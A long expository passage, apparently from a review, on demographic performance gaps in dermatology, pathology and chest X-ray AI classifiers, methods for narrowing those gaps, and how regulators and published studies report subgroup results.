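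In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and argued that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. They trained simple classifiers on the output of two dermatology foundation models (DermLIP and MONET), the general-purpose model DINOv3, and a network trained on skin cancer images. On DDI, balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups. The skin cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

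These gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. Each group had 55 to 77 test images, and about a quarter of DDI images are malignant. If true balanced accuracy were 0.65 in every group, the measured gap between the best and worst groups would still average about 0.11. Kunwor and colleagues also assume that disease is roughly constant across skin tones in DDI, but the counts of common cancers contradict this.

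Their evidence about disease comes from SCIN, a dataset mostly of conditions other than cancer, such as eczema and infections. The cancer network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on SCIN, where guessing among seven categories would give 0.14. On SCIN, DermLIP scored 0.36, MONET 0.34 and DINOv3 0.31. Kunwor and colleagues also checked whether the cancer network's low score came only from the new labels. They used the network's features to find the ten images most similar to each image, then counted how many showed the same condition. The share was 42 percentage points above chance on familiar images but only 6 points above chance on SCIN, compared with 23 for DermLIP, so the cancer network had little usable information about these diseases.

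The drop from 0.62 to 0.21 is good evidence that a model trained on cancer performs poorly on other skin diseases. It does not show that disease matters more than skin tone, because the two scores come from datasets with different categories, and the skin-tone gap comes from a third dataset with only two categories. The drop also reflects any other differences between the image collections.

The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis Using Clinical, Dermoscopic, and Smartphone Images* reports an average AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin, a somewhat smaller gap than the 0.09 to 0.15 in DDI. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant gaps by skin type or in retinal images, but their tests had limited power.

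Models that answer in words still do poorly on DDI. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), SkinGPT-R1 scored 7.1% in its worst skin-tone group, and an older model, LLaVA-Med, scored 1.4% on dark skin. On Fitzpatrick17k, a larger collection without biopsy confirmation, SkinGPT-R1's worst group was the lightest skin, at 41.4%. *Skin-R1* (2025) describes a different model, which scored from 46% (type II) to 55% across the six skin types on part of that collection, with 48% for type VI. These percentages can't be compared with AUROCs.

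### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan these slices differently, so a network can learn to recognise the laboratory, just as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues learned to recognise the hospital. If the racial mix of patients also differs between laboratories, a performance gap between laboratories will look like a gap between races.

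Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* by Vaidya and colleagues. They trained networks on two public collections of slides, mostly from white patients, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. The networks classified slides from white patients correctly more often than slides from Black patients. The gap was 3.7% for distinguishing types of breast cancer, 10.9% for types of lung cancer and 16% for predicting a mutation called IDH1 in brain tumours, though some groups were small.

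Differences between laboratories could plausibly account for the smallest of these gaps, but they would have to be extreme to account for the larger ones on their own. Suppose a network classifies 90% of slides from one laboratory correctly and 75% from another, regardless of race. If the first laboratory prepared 70% of white patients' slides and 40% of Black patients' slides, accuracy would be 85.5% for white patients and 81% for Black patients. That gap of 4.5 points is larger than the one for breast cancer. With the same mix of patients, a gap of 10.9 points would require accuracy at the two laboratories to differ by about 36 points.

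Mass General Brigham's account includes no comparison within laboratories and no test of staining, so the three figures do not isolate the effect of race. Giving more weight to under-represented groups in training narrowed the gaps only slightly. Foundation models narrowed them further but did not eliminate them. The foundation models' features may be less sensitive to staining, or may describe tumours better and so help most where the earlier networks were weakest. Testing the models on slides from the same patients stained in different laboratories could distinguish between these explanations.

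Lin, Tsai and colleagues later tried to remove the gaps during training with FAIR-Path, which they published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. Caruso describes the study in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. The team tested four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types from several institutions and found differences by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

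Some groups had few training slides, but performance gaps also appeared between groups with similar numbers. The researchers suggest two further causes. A cancer may be rarer in one group, so the model trains on fewer examples of it from that group. A model may also identify a cancer by the visible effects of a mutation, much as classifiers can rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, and this works less well in groups where the mutation is less common.

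FAIR-Path uses contrastive learning to make the network's features differ more between slides of different cancers and less between demographic groups. According to Caruso, this cut the disparities by about 88%. If that is the share of disparities that disappeared, between 3% and 4% of tasks would still have one. Such a count can exaggerate the improvement, because a gap counts as removed even if it only shrinks from just above the threshold for statistical significance to just below it.

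The benefit may also be smaller at new hospitals. Tsai (2026), in *A Framework for Trustworthy Multi-Task Prediction and Fairness Inference*, tested a related contrastive learning method that removed about 74% of the significant disparities in the datasets used for training but 44% in external tests. Differences between laboratories are one possible reason. Caruso does not mention controlling for laboratory site in FAIR-Path, and using data from several institutions does not control for it, since each institution can have its own stain and mix of patients.

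## Reweighting and other changes to training, tested inside and outside the original hospital

FAIR-Path is one of many training methods intended to narrow performance gaps between groups. Some change how much each training image counts, and others train the network to discard information about the patient's group. Most require group labels for every training patient but, unlike separate thresholds for each group, do not require them for new patients. Chest X-rays allow a demanding test of these methods because researchers can train a model on one hospital's public images and then measure its gaps at other hospitals.

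### Reweighting and resampling

In ordinary training every image has the same influence on the loss, so the largest groups dominate. Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer kinds of image. Suppose *N* images fall into *K* cells, one for each combination of group and label. To give every cell equal influence, an image in a cell of *n* images needs the weight

*w* = *N*/(*K* × *n*)

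In an invented example with 10,000 images and four cells, the weights are as follows.

| Cell | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, finding present | 1,600 | 1.56 | 2,500 |
| Group A, finding absent | 6,400 | 0.39 | 2,500 |
| Group B, finding present | 200 | 12.5 | 2,500 |
| Group B, finding absent | 1,800 | 1.39 | 2,500 |

The 200 images of group B with the finding make up 2% of the data but now carry a quarter of the weight.

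The real prevalence is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, but in the weighted data it is 50% in both, so recognising the group no longer helps the network predict the label. Weighting by group alone, with weights of 0.625 for group A and 2.5 for group B, would give the groups equal influence but leave prevalence at 20% and 10%. The network could still use group membership as a shortcut. Alloula and colleagues saw the same problem when they grouped images by pacemaker alone.

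Reweighting has two drawbacks. An image with no evidence either way will score about 0.5 instead of 0.2 or 0.1, so someone has to recalibrate the scores before a doctor can read them as probabilities. Label errors in small cells also matter more. If software wrongly labelled 20 of the 200 images in the smallest cell, those 20 would carry as much weight as 640 images from the largest.

Resampling produces the same balance by changing which images the network trains on. Developers can repeat images from the small cells or drop images from the large ones. In the example, dropping images until every cell has 200 would leave only 800 of the 10,000.

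Discarding that much data can work well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested both kinds of resampling on photographs of celebrities and birds, pairs of sentences, and online comments. Accuracy in the worst cell, averaged over the four datasets, was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% when they drew examples from small cells more often, and 78.8% when they dropped examples from large cells.

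They also found that group information mattered most when choosing which trained model to keep. Choosing by average accuracy instead of accuracy in the worst cell lowered worst-cell accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method.

Reweighting can fail when a large network memorises the training images. Once the network classifies all of them confidently and correctly, every loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by 12.5 changes little. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dropping majority images worked for such networks but giving minority images more weight did not. Later work found that the two methods performed about equally well on common benchmarks.

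### Minimising the worst group's loss

Reweighting fixes the weights before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them as training proceeds. If *L*(*g*) is the average loss in group *g*, the aim is to find the network that minimises

max over all groups *g* of *L*(*g*)

Each group has a share *q* of the total influence. After each batch of images, the algorithm multiplies every group's *q* by *e*^(*ηL*), where *L* is the group's loss and *η* is a small constant, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If two groups started with equal shares and their losses stayed at 0.3 and 0.5, the second group's share would reach 88% after 100 batches with *η* = 0.1. Normally, the second group's loss falls as its share grows, and the shares settle when the losses are similar.

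Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed that memorisation undermines this method too. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every cell, but only 41% of new photographs in the worst cell. When they stopped training early, before the networks had memorised the photographs, worst-cell accuracy was 88% with group DRO and 25% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 92% with group DRO and 95% with ordinary training.

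Group DRO has only a small advantage over simple balancing. It averaged 80.5% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, but its lead came entirely from the sentence-pair dataset. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, the same as drawing small cells more often and slightly below dropping images.

A group can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. In MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" labels were least accurate for patients over 80. Group DRO would give these patients more weight in training, which would partly train the model to fit label errors.

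### Removing information about the group

Adversarial training uses two networks. The first turns an X-ray into a list of features and predicts disease from them. The second, called the adversary, uses the same features to predict the patient's group. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the group as well as possible, and adjusts the first network to minimise

disease loss − *λ* × adversary's loss

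The first network therefore improves by detecting disease more accurately or by making the group harder to predict. The constant *λ* sets the balance between these two goals, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Brown and colleagues used much the same method to remove information about age from their networks.

Removing all information about a patient's group can make a model's diagnoses less accurate. Cardiomegaly labels are more common among Black patients than white patients in CheXpert, so even a perfect detector would score Black patients higher on average, and an adversary could use that difference to predict race. A conditional adversary avoids this problem by comparing only patients with the same label. Other methods replace the adversary with a penalty in the loss for any difference between groups' scores among patients with the same label.

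### An early test with skewed training data

Reusing features from a different diagnosis is another way to keep a network from learning a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tried this on 1,296 hospital patients in Michigan with acute respiratory failure. They chose training images so that heart failure always went with one characteristic, such as being 63 or older, and tested on 111 patients in whom the two were unrelated.

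As a remedy, they pretrained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then trained it to detect pneumonia in patients without the artificial correlation. Finally, they froze everything except the last layer, which they trained on the skewed heart failure data. The table gives AUROCs for heart failure.

| Characteristic tied to heart failure in training | Whole network trained on skewed data | Same, after pretraining on public X-rays | Last layer only, after pneumonia training |
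|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 63 or over | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Female | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Black | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Pretraining on public X-rays produced most of the improvement for sex, race and pacemakers. The rest of the remedy added much more for age and body mass index. All the estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of about 0.1, and the training set for race had only about seven patients with heart failure.

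The remedy also left much of the shortcut in place. Heart failure was unrelated to sex in the test patients, so a heart failure score that ignored sex would predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.92 for the network trained entirely on skewed data and still 0.84 after the remedy.

In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues planted a shortcut by smoothing images differently depending on the diagnosis. When the smoothing was easy to recognise, the remedy raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69, but a network trained without the shortcut reached 0.82. The remedy helped much less when the pneumonia data were strongly skewed in the same way.

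Training a small classifier on a frozen foundation model is much the same design, and it does not reliably prevent shortcuts either. Kina and Petersen found that such classifiers relied heavily on chest drains when drains and pneumothorax usually appeared together.

### Simple balancing and levelling down

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained networks to detect "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture, and defined groups by race, sex or age. The simplest alternative was to repeat images from smaller groups until all groups were the same size, and another was to train a separate model for each group. The others included group DRO, adversarial training, penalties on differences between groups' scores, and two methods that give difficult images more weight without using group labels.

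For the worst-served group, no method did significantly better than simple balancing on any measure. Balancing sometimes did better than ordinary training. It equalised only group sizes, so differences in prevalence between the groups remained.

The penalties closed gaps when Zhang and colleagues made them strong enough, but performance worsened for every group. For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, a high *λ* made sensitivity and specificity equal across racial groups, but the AUROC fell sharply in every group and the scores matched the actual frequency of "no finding" less well. No value of *λ* produced an overall gain for any group, and specificity fell wherever sensitivity rose.

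A gap can close because the model gets worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. Suppose a model detects 85 of 100 sick patients in group A and 75 of 100 in group B, and a retrained model detects 75 in each. The gap is gone, but the retrained model misses ten more patients in group A and nobody in group B benefits. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell for the worse-served group too.

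This can happen because a network can satisfy the penalties by detecting less disease. If it gave every patient the same score, each group would have the same sensitivity and the same FPR, but the model would be useless. A large *λ* pushes training toward that result.

Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a model by its error in the group where it performs worst, a standard known as minimax fairness. Under this standard, reducing performance in other groups never counts as an improvement. They also argue that some gaps are clinically justified. If older patients' other diseases make their X-rays harder to interpret, forcing equal performance could leave all patients worse off.

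### Gaps in 3,456 models

A larger study reached a more favourable conclusion about patients from the training hospital, then tested the same models elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which was published before the CheXzero study. They ran each combination of four labels ("no finding", cardiomegaly, effusion and pneumothorax), four ways of grouping patients, six training methods and 12 settings three times. The methods were ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, two adversarial methods, and averaging the network's weights during training.

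Researchers compared how often networks missed disease in two groups at a time, such as Black and white patients or patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the two age groups. Balancing the test patients by age, race and disease prevalence narrowed some gaps, but others remained significant.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much demographic information each frozen network encoded. Networks that encoded more of it tended to have larger gaps.

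| Label | Grouping | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

The published p-values imply that each correlation was computed from about 25 to 35 networks. That is enough to rule out chance for the strongest correlations, but they do not show that the encoding caused the gaps, because the networks also differed in training settings such as the learning rate, which can affect both the encoding and how a network classifies disease. The shortcut test by Brown and colleagues changed the encoding more directly.

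In the MIMIC-CXR images that Zhang and colleagues used, 63% of images of patients aged 18 to 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 23% of images of patients over 80. As Bernhardt and colleagues argued, a network that recognises age can learn this difference and then miss more disease in young patients.

### Closing the gap at the original hospital

In contrast to the 2022 comparison, several methods narrowed gaps with little loss of AUROC. An ordinary network for detecting cardiomegaly had a 20-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and adversarial training could nearly eliminate this gap while keeping a similar AUROC, and the same was true when the researchers used the AUROC of the worst-served group instead. Resampling also helped in some cases.

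The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they had different aims. Zhang and colleagues looked for methods that improved results for the worst-served group, and increased the penalties until sensitivity and specificity were both equal across groups. Yang and colleagues asked how small the gap between groups in one error rate could be for a given AUROC. Shifting one group's scores can narrow the gap in missed disease without changing that group's AUROC, though it may widen the gap in false alarms. Yang and colleagues report that the two gaps usually grew and shrank together, but not for every label and grouping.

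Fairer networks had other disadvantages. For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences between groups in how well their scores matched actual frequencies. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. This is the conflict that *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* predicts when prevalence differs between groups. The same score could mean a different risk in a young patient than in an old one. Fairer "no finding" networks also had lower average precision, which summarises the share of positive calls that are correct across thresholds.

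### What happened at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on CheXpert, the NIH images, PadChest, VinDr and the SIIM pneumothorax dataset. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC on these datasets too, but a small subgroup gap in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Among 16 combinations of label and grouping, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three.

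The correlation between a network's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, so networks that were fairer in Boston were almost always fairer elsewhere. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

A gap can open at a new hospital even if the model was fair at the old one. If a gap is one group's error rate minus another's, then

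new gap = old gap + change in first group − change in second group

A "no finding" network trained on CheXpert missed disease about equally often in women and men in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and 0.8 in men, creating a gap of 3.2 points after rounding. Removing the gap on CheXpert could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there. The change might come from differences in labels, equipment or the mix of diseases, which the calculation does not separate.

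Developers who cannot test at the new hospital need another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules, considering only models whose AUROC in Boston was close to the best. They measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap available, across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and grouping. Choosing the model that encoded the least information about the group worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

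The training method that kept gaps smallest on average was unconditional adversarial training, which removes information about the group without considering the diagnosis. Its advantage seems modest. In an article for MIT News, Trafton describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than models trained to improve results for the worst-served group.

The reported p-values, one of them about 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the certainty because they come from treating 1,000 random resamples as separate observations, as in the later CheXzero study. There were only 42 combinations, and many shared the same images. Of the external datasets, only CheXpert records race, so the results on racial gaps depend on one other hospital. SIIM comes from the same place as the NIH images, so the two are not fully independent.

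Even with these reservations, the study is strong evidence that a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another, since the failures appeared across several findings and groupings. Haoran Zhang, who led the study with Yang, advises in Trafton's article that hospitals test any outside model on their own patients and train on their own data when they have enough.

### Retraining only the classifier

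More recent attempts often leave the main network unchanged, so they require much less computation. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) took a network already trained on CheXpert and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones' errors. They trained about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million, and tested the method on cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and effusion.

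They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of positive predictions that are correct at different sensitivities. The original network's AUPRC differed by 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 points between patients older and younger than 70, and 8.7 points between racial groups.

These starting gaps are difficult to interpret because AUPRC depends on prevalence. A model that scored patients at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence in each group. In this CheXpert sample, cardiomegaly prevalence was 18.3% in Black patients and 11.5% in white patients, so random scoring would produce a gap of nearly 7 points. Averaged over the four findings, random scoring would produce gaps of about 0.5 points by sex, 6 by age and 5.5 by race. Differences in prevalence may therefore account for much of the gaps the researchers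 set out to remove.

Mottez and colleagues also checked whether radiologists disagreed more about X-rays from some groups, which could make those labels less reliable. Eight radiologists had read the CheXpert test examinations. The table shows the average share who disagreed with the majority.

| Group | Patients | Radiologists who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 202 | 9.3% |
| Women | 125 | 9.6% |
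| Younger | 196 | 8.8% |
| Older | 131 | 10.0% |
| White | 276 | 9.6% |
| Asian | 51 | 8.7% |

They concluded that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps. The check supports only the conclusion that these radiologists disagreed at similar rates in the groups listed. Those groups do not include Black patients, who had the highest prevalence of cardiomegaly. Radiologists can also make the same mistake, and the check does not cover errors by the software that labelled the training images.

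The largest reductions in subgroup gaps came from combining XGBoost with active learning, which repeatedly adds the images a model is least certain about to its training set. The researchers started with 15,000 images and added 2,000 in each of ten rounds. They report smaller gaps by sex, age and race on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

| | White women | Asian women | Black women | Largest difference |
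|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

Most of the narrowing came from better detection in white and Black women rather than from the slight decline in Asian women. But the changes are small. If the test set had 300 Black women with effusion, the standard error of their miss rate would be about 2 percentage points. Miss rates of 14% to 16% also mean that sensitivity was only 84% to 86%, which conflicts with the reported use of thresholds that kept it above 95%.

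XGBoost did not remove subgroup gaps in a much larger collection of 1.3 million X-rays. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a 2025 conference abstract by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, used three foundation models and two methods to classify the X-rays as normal or abnormal. One method compared each image with typical normal and abnormal examples that were balanced across demographic groups. The other trained XGBoost on a foundation model's output.

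| Foundation model | AUROC with balanced examples | AUROC with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Rad-DINO | 0.828 | 0.952 |
| CheXagent | 0.874 | 0.968 |
| Google's model | 0.865 | 0.963 |

On frontal views, XGBoost greatly improved accuracy, but demographic gaps persisted with all three models. Age gaps were the largest, reaching 28 percentage points for missed disease and 30 for false alarms. Chavoshi and colleagues did not compare XGBoost with an ordinary last layer, so their results do not directly contradict those of Mottez and colleagues. Chavoshi's results do show that changing the classifier is not enough to make gaps small.

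### Does encoding less information make a model fairer?

The latest comparison gives reason to question the rule of choosing models that encode little demographic information. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept Rad-DINO frozen and added three classifiers to it. The first was a linear layer, and the second added a small network before the linear layer. The third, attention pooling, combined information from several of Rad-DINO's internal layers and from different parts of the image. They trained all three on MIMIC-CXR to detect eight labels and tested them on patients resampled to balance the demographic groups.

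| AUROC | Linear layer | Small network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Identifying Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling detected every finding best and encoded race most strongly. It narrowed some gaps in diagnostic AUROC and widened others. For example, gaps between racial groups shrank for lung lesions but grew for pneumonia. Only the gaps between X-ray views shrank fairly consistently as the classifiers became more complex.

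Gupta and colleagues then changed which internal layers attention pooling used. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.880 with early layers and 0.951 with late layers. Yet some of the largest gaps appeared with early layers, which should have given the fairest results if encoding race caused the gaps.

This does not refute the correlation that Yang and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a shared threshold, which change when one group's scores shift, while Gupta and colleagues compared AUROCs, which do not. If a network uses race mainly to adjust scores for prevalence, stronger encoding of race could widen gaps in error rates without changing gaps in AUROC. Measuring both in the same models would test this explanation. Gupta and colleagues also compared only four combinations of layers at one hospital, and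 early layers may produce larger gaps simply because they contain less useful information about disease.

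## Subgroup reporting for cleared devices and published models

A hospital that buys a classifier usually cannot retrain it or examine its internal layers. To learn whether it works equally well across patient groups, the hospital depends on its own tests, regulators' documents and published studies, but the documents and studies contain little on the subject.

### Summaries from regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for medical devices it authorises. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The test patients' race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of the devices, and socioeconomic information for under 1%. According to Bissoto and colleagues, patients'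 ages were reported for under 19%.

Almarie and colleagues then examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024, three quarters of them in radiology. Sex appeared in 73 summaries (43.5%) and race or ethnicity in 26 (15.5%). About as many devices had race data in 2024 as in the previous 29 years combined (3.6% of 692, or about 25). But only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, which a buyer would want to see for each group.

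Of these 168 devices, 159 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device that is equivalent on average may still work less well for some groups.

Reviews of these documents disagree on how often they report demographics, probably because the reviewers used different definitions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found no demographic information about the study population for 95.5% of devices, but another review found ages for nearly 19% of a similar set. Lin and colleagues also found no assessment of bias for 91.3% of devices, and the few assessments mostly covered sex and age. They caution that a summary can omit evidence the FDA received, so some manufacturers may have run subgroup tests that the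 public cannot see.

According to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Japan's regulator published no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved products reviewed. Three products (15%) had figures by scanner manufacturer. One of them, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers.

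### Published studies of commercial products

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), a review published in June, collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial AI products on patients. Only 392 of the studies gave the number of patients in any demographic group, and 77 gave both the numbers and the product's performance. However, the press release about the review, Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), describes all 545 as having demographic subgroup data. The release was the source for news reports in September 2026 that studies of radiology AI rarely include results for demographic groups.

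| Characteristic | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with numbers and performance by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 79 of 545 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 (8%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Any of the three | 392 of 545 (72%) | 77 (14%) |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate. Nguyen and colleagues' test of ProFound on breast scans is one of the eight studies with results by race, but it included no women with cancer, so it could not measure sensitivity by race.

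Studies of chest X-ray products reported performance by subgroup more often than most, in 24 of 79 studies, compared with 21 of 215 for CT. For more than half of the products, Walston and colleagues found only one study of any kind.

The review concludes that subgroup reporting has not become more common. However, it estimates that the odds of a study including subgroup results rose by 4% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so a slow improvement is still possible. It also found no link between subgroup reporting and manufacturer funding, but that interval runs from half the odds to nearly double. One author searched for studies in November 2024, so the review misses later work such as the large Emory study of Lunit's breast screening product.

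Research on models that are not for sale has similar omissions. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of AI studies in highly cited eye journals between 2020 and 2023 reported patients' sex or gender, and 35.8% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry.

Prospective evidence is even scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

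### How much an average can hide

Walston and colleagues calculated how badly a product could perform in one group without spoiling its overall result. Suppose a product detects 84 of every 100 cases and 47 of the 100 are women. If all 16 missed cases are women, the product detects 31 of 47, a sensitivity of 66%. In general, if *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is the group's share of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

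1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

or zero if that is negative. Walston and colleagues applied this to the typical racial mix in the studies they collected.

| Group | Typical share of patients | Lowest possible sensitivity, overall 90% | Lowest possible sensitivity, overall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 85% | 92% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 29% | 64% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 26% |

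These limits describe the most extreme outcome, in which every missed case falls in one group, and they assume that each group's share of the cases equals its share of the patients. Measured racial gaps are far smaller, but a buyer who has only the overall figure cannot rule out a large gap in a small group.

### Guidelines and legal duties

Several guidelines cover what researchers should report. For studies of prediction models, TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals in key subgroups. For AI in medical imaging, CLAIM recommends reporting the characteristics of the patients in each dataset. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and includes items on bias and fairness. GMJ News' *New STARD-AI Guideline Sets Global Standard for Reporting AI Diagnostic Studies* (2026) presents it as a remedy for fragmented reporting. STANDING Together recommends that dataset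 creators document which groups are included or missing, and that dataset users check performance in groups at risk of harm.

None of these guidelines is legally binding. A journal can require a checklist, but that affects only manufacturers that submit a paper. Walston and colleagues point out that neither US nor European regulators require manufacturers to publish the evidence behind an approval.

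The FDA's advice to manufacturers is not binding either. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers test AI devices in relevant subgroups and describe the results to users. It also included a template for a "model card", a short standard summary of a model. The FDA can still ask for missing data before it authorises a device, which gives its advice more force than a journal's checklist.

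The Section 1557 rule puts a firmer duty on hospitals, which must try to identify tools that could discriminate. But the rule does not require manufacturers to publish results by group, so hospitals may lack the data they need to identify these tools.

From January 2025, another federal rule required developers of certified electronic health record systems to show users background information on the predictive tools they supplied, including how the tools had been tested for fairness. The rule would usually not have applied to an image classifier that a hospital bought separately. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing the requirement.

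Runquist wrote in November 2026, as federal requirements were being narrowed, so he addresses the health system leaders who decide what to buy. He provides a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and a lighter approach for small hospitals. A contract can require a vendor to provide subgroup results even where no regulation does, though large hospital systems are better placed than small ones to insist on this.

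The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats most diagnostic software as high-risk, so developers must examine their data for possible biases. The instructions for use must also include performance for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used, but only "where appropriate", which is open to interpretation. These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, and in December it proposed that most of them no longer apply directly to medical devices.

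Europe's separate medical device rules already apply, but they require a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so most imaging software is exempt. A CE mark, which shows that a product meets these rules, is therefore not evidence that it performs equally well across groups.

### Checking the data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed a tool that looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The tool is called G-AUDIT, short for Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing, and the name contains the two conditions a shortcut must meet:

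- Utility means that knowing the attribute helps predict the label.
- Detectability means that a model can recover the attribute from the image or text.

A classifier can use a feature as a shortcut only if the feature is detectable in the image and correlated with the disease in the training data. Chest drains meet both conditions in most pneumothorax datasets. A scanner's mark is easy to detect, but it doesn't help predict a disease that is equally common among patients imaged on each scanner. A patient's income may predict disease, but a network cannot use it if nothing in the image reveals it. Recorded race is detectable on chest X-rays, so the risk that a classifier will use it as a shortcut depends mainly on how much disease prevalence differs between racial groups in the training data.

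The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes two tests. In an image collection, the attributes with the highest risk were image height, image width and year of collection. In health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, the doctor's specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

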